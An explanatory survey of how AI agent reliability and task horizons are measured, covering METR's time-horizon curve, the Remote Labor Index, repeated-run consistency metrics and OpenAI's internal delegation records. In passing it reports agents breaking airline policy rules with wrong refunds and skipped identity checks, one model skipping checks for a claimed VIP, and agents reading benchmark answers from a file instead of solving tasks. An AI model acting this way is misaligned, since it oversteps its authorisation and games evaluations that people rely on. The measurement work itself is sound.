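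The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for an AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled and plotted each model's ability $\alpha_j$, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart is therefore still a good ranking of ability, even where the conversion into minutes is wrong.

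This also weakens the 99% calculation, because going from an hour down to 19 seconds crosses the whole flat stretch, where human time is a very weak guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian similarly point out that the line that fits tasks lasting hours may not fit tasks lasting weeks.

The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's own estimates within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as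 large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. When Barry left out the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

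The growth rate seems more trustworthy than any single horizon, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But the growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Tests built from real work

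METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rates each one on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. The tasks have a clear scope, need little outside knowledge and are scored automatically. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people, rather than a program, judge the whole result. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from METR's data far exceed the horizons that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work.

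The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People compare its work with what the freelancer delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This rise over 13 months is strong evidence that agents are improving at work well beyond software tasks with automatic scores.

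The result for GPT-6 Astra also shows that a horizon leaves out a lot. The model can finish week-long tasks in METR's suite, but it produced acceptable work on only about a fifth of these projects. Part of the difference must come from the fields, since a floor plan or an animation requires skills that METR doesn't test. Part probably comes from the standard, because a client can reject work for many reasons that a scoring program wouldn't detect.

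AlphaEval also takes its tasks from real work, and the project included a survey of 27 companies. The best combination of model and harness scored an average of 64.41. This average is harder to interpret than the Remote Labor Index because, on its own, it doesn't show whether an agent did about two thirds of the tasks perfectly or every task about two thirds as well as it should have, and a company would treat those two agents very differently.

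For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the standard on a single task. The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

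The models came closest on the narrow job of analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor's level. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for making agents dependable through self-review, because an agent that overrates a poor report is unlikely to revise it.

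Epoch AI's test covers one small organisation with high standards, so it can't show how often agents would satisfy other employers. But it suggests that turning a good draft into finished work remains hard even for the best models.

### Half the tasks, or every task half the time

A 50% success rate can describe two different kinds of agent. One solves half of the tasks every time and never solves the others. The other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both try each task six times, the first succeeds on all six attempts for half of the tasks, but the second does so for only about 1.6% ($0.5^6$). Their 50% horizons could be identical, but their pass^k scores, which measure the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, would differ.

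Real agents fall in between, probably closer to the first. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which was close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all models. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if every run were independent.

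A company that wants to use an agent can test which of its tasks the agent handles consistently and delegate only those, as long as new requests resemble the ones it tested.

The curve also doesn't show when in a long task an agent goes wrong, because each point comes from a different task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which re-analyses METR's individual runs, points out that the curve can be read as the risk of failure building up over one job only if tasks of different lengths begin in comparable ways, and nobody has established that they do. An eight-hour task may be hard from its first minute. A company therefore can't use the curve to decide how often a person should check on an agent during a long job.

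Like τ-bench, these tests mainly score the end result. METR's program marks the submitted solution, and the judges of the Remote Labor Index compare finished work, so an agent that deleted somebody else's files on the way to a correct answer could still pass. Both tests count all failures equally, however much damage they did.

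## Repeated tests of how consistently agents behave

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at it the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens by running the same tasks repeatedly with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They also reworded the tasks, made the tools fail and asked each agent how confident it was.

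They conclude that agents became far more accurate over those two years but only slightly more reliable. This is true of consistency in the narrow sense, since even the best models get different results on repeated attempts at many tasks. But agents now solve many more tasks on every attempt, which matters a lot to companies, and their main reliability score gives little weight to that change.

### Two agents with the same average

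Suppose that two booking agents both succeed on 80% of attempts. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks, while agent B has an 80% chance on any task. Two measures can tell them apart. If an agent solves task $t$ with probability $p_t$, there are $T$ tasks and attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}.$$

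Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Over eight attempts, agent A scores 0.80 on both measures. Agent B scores almost 1 on pass@8 but only $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$ on pass^8. Pass@8 matters to a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, but an airline needs a high pass^8 because eight customers with the same request get one attempt each.

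Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't reward ability. For each task they take the share of runs that succeeded, $\hat p_t$. The task's score is then equal to

$$1 - 4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t),$$

and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. Agent A scores 1.0, as does an agent that fails every task on every run. Agent B, with $\hat p_t = 0.8$ on every task, scores $1 - 4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$, the lowest score possible for an agent with 80% accuracy.

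The measured score is too high on average when there are few runs. Over five runs of a given task, agent B would have about a one-in-three chance of passing all five, and its expected measured score would be 0.49 instead of 0.36.

The February 2026 preprint of the paper had the opposite problem. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even if the agent had passed four runs out of five, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the paper's companion dashboard. The consistency figures in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's blog post about the preprint, are out of date because the post predates the correction.

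### How the tests worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on the 165 questions in the GAIA benchmark's validation set and 26 airline tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. People find the GAIA questions conceptually simple, but an agent must search the web, read files or run code to answer them. A program compares each answer with the correct one. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 in which Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

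Each agent went through the same procedure.

1. It attempted every task five times, with the random element in its choice of words switched off where the provider allowed this.
2. It attempted five rewordings of each task. GPT-4o wrote these in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.
3. It repeated the tasks while a program interfered with each tool call with probability 0.2, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors or limits on the number of requests.
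4. It repeated them with the tools' data in a different format. For example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.
5. After finishing a task, it rated its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100.
6. GPT-4o read the trajectories and looked for broken rules.

Rabanser and colleagues used the results to calculate twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1. They grouped these into four categories, which they took from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

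| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when users reword the task |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; mildness of the violations that occur |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

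### How often agents changed their results

The dashboard gives GPT-5.5 an outcome consistency of 0.829 on the airline tasks, which is hard to interpret on its own, but the published scores are enough to recover the underlying counts. The paper describes five runs per task, but the scores for these 26 tasks fit three. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes out of 78 runs (three per task), while no number of successes out of 130 (five per task) gives that percentage.

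A task with mixed results across three runs scores 1/9, so GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 means that it had mixed results on exactly five tasks. Because it succeeded in 62 runs overall, it must have passed 18 or 19 tasks on all three runs and 23 or 24 at least once.

The same calculation works for other models. The scores for Google's models come from Princeton University's *Provider*. The other scores come from the dashboard's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

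| Model | Successes in 78 runs | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | Tasks passed every time (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 0.76 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 0.73 | 8 | 10 to 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 0.66 | 10 | 12 to 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 0.79 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 0.79 | 6 | 18 or 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 0.83 | 5 | 18 or 19 |
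| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0.86 | 4 | 19 |

The number of tasks with mixed results has hardly fallen since Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 differ by a single task, which is too little to establish a trend. Claude 3 Haiku was mostly consistent because it failed most tasks every time, while the newest models pass about 70% of the tasks every time. An airline would see this as a large gain in reliability, but it barely changes outcome consistency.

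Agents vary more on GAIA. *Benchmark*, the GAIA page of Princeton University's dashboard, lists an outcome consistency of 0.60 for GPT-5.5, which means its results were mixed, right in some runs and wrong in others, on somewhere between 42% and 63% of the questions. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash tie for the highest outcome consistency (0.84), although their accuracies are 13% and 79% respectively.

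Agents also vary in how they reach a result. Suppose the booking agent looks up a reservation, searches for a new seat, cancels the old booking and makes a new one. On another run, it cancels before it searches. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the agent scores 1.0 on the metric for mix. The metric for order counts the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. These runs differ by two edits over four actions, so the score is 0.5.

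Averaged over both benchmarks, models scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for the mix of actions but only between 0.58 and 0.78 for their order. A different order is often harmless, but in this example an agent that cancels before checking for seats could leave the customer without a flight.

An agent's costs also vary between runs. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for resource consistency. This score is $\exp(-\overline{CV})$, where $\overline{CV}$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over measures such as cost and time. A score of 0.61 means the standard deviation is about half the mean, so a task that costs a dollar on average might cost 50 cents or $1.50.

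Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. That is plausible, but smaller models also fail more tasks on every run, which raises their consistency scores.

### Why agents vary at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature zero it always chooses the most probable one, so the same input should always produce the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

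Rounding is part of the reason agents behave inconsistently. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. A model does an enormous number of such sums for each word. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the sums can depend on how many requests arrive at once, so an agent can behave differently when the server is busy.

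The difference is usually too small to matter. But if two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues from different text. For an agent, the different word may lead to a different tool call, which returns different data for the next step.

The tests had other sources of variation. Providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, so those models ran at the default settings, presumably with some randomness. GAIA agents read live web pages, and in τ-bench another language model plays the customer. The scores therefore measure variation in the whole test setup, not only in the model.

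Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that a provider can remove the variation that comes from rounding by fixing the order of the sums whatever the load, though this is somewhat slower. This makes errors easier to reproduce and investigate, but it doesn't make an agent right more often. If agent B always gave the same response to the same message, it would have an outcome consistency of 1.0 but could still fail a fifth of requests. Its response could also change if the message were worded differently, so a customer's typo might turn a success into a failure.

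### Faulty tools and reworded requests

Robustness is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

Agents tolerated faulty tools well. Averaged over both benchmarks, 13 of the 15 models scored at least 0.92, and eight of them scored 1.00 after rounding. The agents handled new data formats nearly as well.

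The test of faulty tools was milder than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so all three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases ($0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$). If the actual code works like this, faults reach the agent on about 2% of its calls, and an agent that makes ten calls will usually encounter none.

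Most of the injected faults also produce an error message. A fault that looks like a normal result may be harder for an agent to notice. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 customer-support tasks at an invented computer shop. In one, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't sell those cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way.

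Rewording caused more trouble. On GAIA, models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy when GPT-4o rewrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69%, so its accuracy fell from 47% to about 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released a year later, kept 88%. The losses were generally smaller on the airline tasks, probably because the agent has only a few tools there, so a slight misreading often leads to the same tool call.

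Some of the loss may come from the rewordings themselves. In one example from the paper, "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me---three total", which an agent could reasonably take to mean hand luggage. That example comes from a more heavily reworded set that the main results don't use, but if GPT-4o made similar changes in the main set, agents lost marks for lacking information that the user never gave them.

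### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

An airline could accept occasional errors more easily if the agent flagged the cases it was unsure about. Calibration and discrimination both matter for this. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks where it gives 80% confidence. An agent that discriminates well is more confident on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails.

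To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence, and calculate

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks fall into group $b$, $\bar y_b$ is the share that succeeded and $\bar c_b$ is the average confidence. The measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received more confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

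Agent B could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80% confidence every time, but the airline couldn't use those reports to decide which cancellations to check. To send the riskiest tenth of cases to a person, the airline needs discrimination, meaning that the agent reports lower confidence in the cases it is more likely to get wrong.

Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination often hasn't. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On the airline tasks, discrimination was close to chance for both models, at 0.53 and 0.52.

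Gemini's better calibration score may not mean that its confidence is a better guide to when it will fail. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a calibration score of 0.79 and an accuracy of 79% on GAIA, and a score of 0.81 and an accuracy of 81% on the airline tasks. The simplest explanation is that the model still reports nearly 100% confidence every time and is now right more often.

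GPT-5.5 did better on the airline tasks. Its calibration was 0.89, well above its accuracy, and its discrimination was 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model has difficulty telling what it knows from what it doesn't, which seems to conflict with these scores. Judging a finished task may be easier than judging a fact from memory, because the agent has already seen any error messages and the customer's replies.

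The predictability score itself is the Brier score, which combines both properties:

$$1 - \overline{(c-y)^2},$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence, $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the bar stands for the average over all tasks. It also rises with accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 79.5% of tasks and always reports 79.5% confidence would score 0.837, although it has no idea which tasks it failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844.

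### Broken rules

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked each run for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks and exceptions that the policy didn't allow. Newer models broke these rules much less often. Claude 3 Haiku's score corresponds to violations in 50 of its 78 runs, and GPT-5.5's score corresponds to violations in five. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across all models.

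Agents still commit serious violations. Each violating run receives a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for its worst violation. GPT-5.5's average weight was 0.6, so at least one of the five runs must have had the highest weight. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, with two violating runs, both at the lowest weight.

The severity scale is also lenient. In GPT-4o's instructions, a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 is "high", with exposure of personal data as an example, but the metric counts these scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5.

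Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is not a fully reliable judge. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it judged, and it may have missed some violations or reported others that didn't occur. Any such errors would affect only the safety scores. The consistency results don't depend on GPT-4o, because a program determined whether each run succeeded.

### How much reliability has improved

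Overall reliability rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while accuracy rose from 17% to 80%. The best model in the study reached a reliability of 0.87. These figures support the claim that reliability improved slowly, but the two scales aren't comparable. An agent that fails nearly every task can score well for consistency, and it has little accuracy to lose when someone rewords a question, so reliability scores start high.

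Between those two models, consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97, while predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.81. About four fifths of the improvement in reliability therefore came from predictability, which is measured by the Brier score, and that score improves with accuracy even if nothing else changes. Without that effect, the gain would be even smaller than the paper reports.

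Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement unless accuracy is nearly perfect. They are answering the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. The limits on pass^8 support their argument, since for an agent with average accuracy $a$ it must lie between $a^8$ and $a$. At 80% accuracy, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.80. At 99%, it can only be between 0.92 and 0.99, so an airline would learn little more from measuring consistency.

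An agent that passes every benchmark task as written could still fail when a customer words the same request differently, for example by writing "pls" or omitting a word. Only a test that includes reworded tasks would reveal this.

The reliability a company needs also depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of tasks can still be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews what it writes. The same agent would be unacceptable in an unattended refund process. They suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before letting an agent work alone.

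### How far the results apply

Two benchmarks are a narrow base, especially since the same model can behave so differently on them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for overall consistency on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. With only 26 airline tasks, one more task with mixed results lowers outcome consistency by 0.03, so small differences between models mean little. (A later section covers what few trials can establish.)

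The study also ran each benchmark with only one harness, although the choice of harness can matter a lot. According to *HAL*, the same Princeton University team's wider leaderboard for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, another benchmark, once the team replaced its own harness with one that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team declared the benchmark solved after also correcting some grading errors by hand. A better harness might also make agents more consistent, for example by checking an answer before submitting it, but the study didn't test this.

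The faulty answer keys in τ-bench had a large effect on some results. When an agent solves a task correctly but the key is wrong, the agent looks both incapable and overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a calibration score of 0.56 on the original 50 tasks, compared with 72% and 0.77 on the 26 verified tasks. Consistency didn't improve reliably across models, which makes sense because an agent that solves a task every time can be marked wrong every time, and that still counts as consistent.

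The team found a different problem with GAIA, where agents could get the correct answers from a file in a directory they could open or from public websites. An agent that looks up the answers appears accurate and consistent without solving the tasks. Before producing the final results, the team removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host them.

Testing other models would help more than further corrections. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, and the team had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final version. The results therefore don't cover the models with the longest time horizons, such as GPT-6 Astra.

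Evidence from other groups is less direct. In Ritchie and colleagues' customer-support tests of December 2025, even the best model failed about 40% of tasks. Weaker models mostly chose the wrong tools or planned badly, while stronger ones missed things a person would infer. For example, GPT-5 didn't recognise a refund request as a return, although the customer had mentioned the package had arrived. The study reports completion rates but not how often repeated runs agree, so it doesn't show whether a model would miss such an inference every time.

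### Making agents more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency without testing ways to improve it, but their results suggest that giving agents narrower tasks would help. They think agents were more consistent on the airline tasks partly because these tasks involve few tools and there are few valid ways to complete them. A company can create similar conditions by giving an agent fewer tools and a fixed order of steps, though the agent will then handle fewer kinds of request.

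Another option is to run an agent several times and take the majority result. If agent B's attempts are independent, the majority result of five is correct 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single attempt. Agent A gains nothing, because all five attempts at a task have the same result. On a task that an agent solves only 30% of the time, a majority vote over five independent attempts lowers the chance of success to 16%, while making the outcome more consistent.

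Real agents resemble agent A closely enough that voting should help less than the 94% suggests. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates overstates their combined reliability. Agents also have to vote before any irreversible action, such as cancelling a ticket, because they can't each take it and compare the results afterwards.

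A failure that happens every time is easier to deal with than an occasional one. Adelante, a vendor, ran customer-support tests that included a request to skip the usual checks for a VIP. GPT-5.5 fell for this trap on all three runs. GPT-5.4 passed that test every time but was inconsistent on claims about missing or used goods. A vendor's own test is weak evidence about which model is better. Still, a company that saw these results could send every VIP request to a person, but it would have no such simple rule for handling GPT-5.4's occasional errors.

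## Records from agents in use, and surveys of the people who build and use them

In a benchmark, researchers choose the tasks in advance and decide how to score them. People who use agents for their own work choose the tasks themselves, often explain them loosely, and step in when they lose patience. Records of such use are scarcer than test results and harder to interpret, but they come from the conditions that matter to a company deploying an agent. In the best of these records, agents complete much shorter tasks than their benchmark results suggest.

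### OpenAI's record of delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out in two parts, in September and November, and covers the coding agents that its research staff use. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the main result of the November part is how often agents finished a delegated task without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
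|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI explained in September how it calculates success rates. A classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR got most of its task lengths by timing professionals. OpenAI also left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. This exclusion probably inflates the success rates, because agents do best on work whose results are easy to check.

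In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described these as tasks that took *agents* four to eight hours, and people make the same mistake about METR's time horizon. If the November rates leave out assisted successes, and people still helped with more than half of all successes in October, then agents finished over 70% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks with or without help. An intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had gone wrong, since the researcher may have changed their mind, but somebody had to be available to intervene.

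Success also varies widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. With differences this large, a change in what people delegate can look like progress. Suppose that researchers at first delegated only inference coding, with a success rate of 25%, and later switched 39% of their requests to checks on training runs. The overall rate would become

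$$0.39 \times 0.79 + 0.61 \times 0.25 \approx 0.46,$$

although the model hadn't improved at all.

Something like this did happen, though surely on a smaller scale. Monitoring runs was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August, and The Rundown AI warns that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. Better models almost certainly explain part of the improvement too, since benchmark scores rose steeply over these months.

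OpenAI's figures for running time are more dramatic, but they are a poor guide to how well agents work. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. Even if agents never stopped, a researcher would need at least two to reach that total. The median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Use is very uneven. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, and Fortune described a few people who were comfortable with many agents while most used them sparingly.

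More activity has not clearly produced more research. In a LessWrong thread, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off, while the amount of text the agents process has grown about tenfold since July. The extra work was not necessarily wasted, because experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI names as a separate limit.

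The researchers gave mixed reports. In interviews they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Agents can apparently be very valuable even to people who expect to discard much of their work. But checking that work takes time, and some errors are found only after publication. In October, OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

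Other developers publish less about success rates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says agents are automating some components while people remain involved. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't be compared with OpenAI's success rate, which is a share of delegated tasks rather than of all the work.

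### The gap between benchmarks and internal records

Naam argues from the internal data that influential charts of AI progress are badly wrong. Naam compares two estimates of a model's 80% horizon. One comes from real work inside OpenAI or Google. The other predicts the horizon METR's tests would give, based on the model's score on Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The benchmark-based estimate is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

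Naam also compares the internal figures with the best models available on 1 September, which have an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If METR's logistic curve also describes delegated work, and the typical task in each band lasts 2.8 or 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), the slope is

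$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.46/0.54) - \ln(0.35/0.65)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66.$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is then about 2.2 hours, and the 80% horizon is

$$t_{0.8} = 2.2 \times \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/0.66} \approx 0.27 \text{ hours},$$

or 16 minutes. This is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands.

The 50% horizon is safer to compare because it falls inside the two-to-four-hour band. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. If that model did most of the delegated work in October, METR's figure is about 18 times OpenAI's internal one.

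Naam's addendum takes up three objections. One is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. It combines many benchmarks into a single index, so it could easily be a poor guide to performance on long tasks, and a different conversion would change the 33 and the 41. But the comparison at 50% doesn't use ECI, and the gap there is still large.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR designs its tasks to be solvable, whereas people at work sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as fixing a fault in a system they have no access to. If a tenth of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated were impossible, the agents completed 51% and 39% of the possible tasks in the two bands, and the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, and the gap at 80% would shrink by a factor of 2.7.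 The gap at 50% would shrink less, from 18 times to about ten. We can't tell from OpenAI's published rates how many tasks were impossible.

The third possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's models have improved faster on ECI since late 2025 and now set the frontier. The ratio of 133 therefore partly reflects how far OpenAI is behind Anthropic. The ratio of 33 avoids this problem because it compares OpenAI's record with OpenAI's own model. Agents might still do better on real work at Anthropic than elsewhere, but Naam criticises the company for not publishing data detailed enough to tell. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, but on clearly defined tasks, which Naam considers unrepresentative.

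An hour of human work may also differ between the two sources. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a task that OpenAI rates at three hours might take one of METR's professionals nine, which would reduce the gap by a factor of three.

People's choices about what to delegate could bias the comparison in either direction. If researchers give agents only the work they expect them to finish, the success rate will be higher than it would be across all their work, and the true gap would then be larger than Naam's. But more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Someone running four agents can give one of them a task it will probably fail, which lowers the success rate.

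Some of the gap is almost certainly real. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible and METR's professionals needed three times as long as OpenAI's researchers, the gap would be about fourfold at 80% success and threefold at 50%. Both assumptions favour the benchmarks, so a gap of between five and 15 times seems more likely. This is smaller than Naam's figure, but a company that used METR's figures to decide how much work to delegate would still expect far too much of agents. Agents are weak at work that no program can check, which probably explains part of the gap.

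Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The published rates also suggest this. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. From March to October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon rose only to 16 minutes. This is weak evidence, with two data points for each month, but it would fit Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents have become much more capable without becoming much more consistent.

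### How builders trade capability for control

Companies that build agents for customers or office staff have been much more cautious than OpenAI's researchers. For their ICML paper *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot.

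Of these agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A booking agent can move a customer to a later flight with four tool calls, but ten steps would be too few for most of the long software tasks in METR's suite. The limit gives a person a chance to catch an error before many later steps depend on it.

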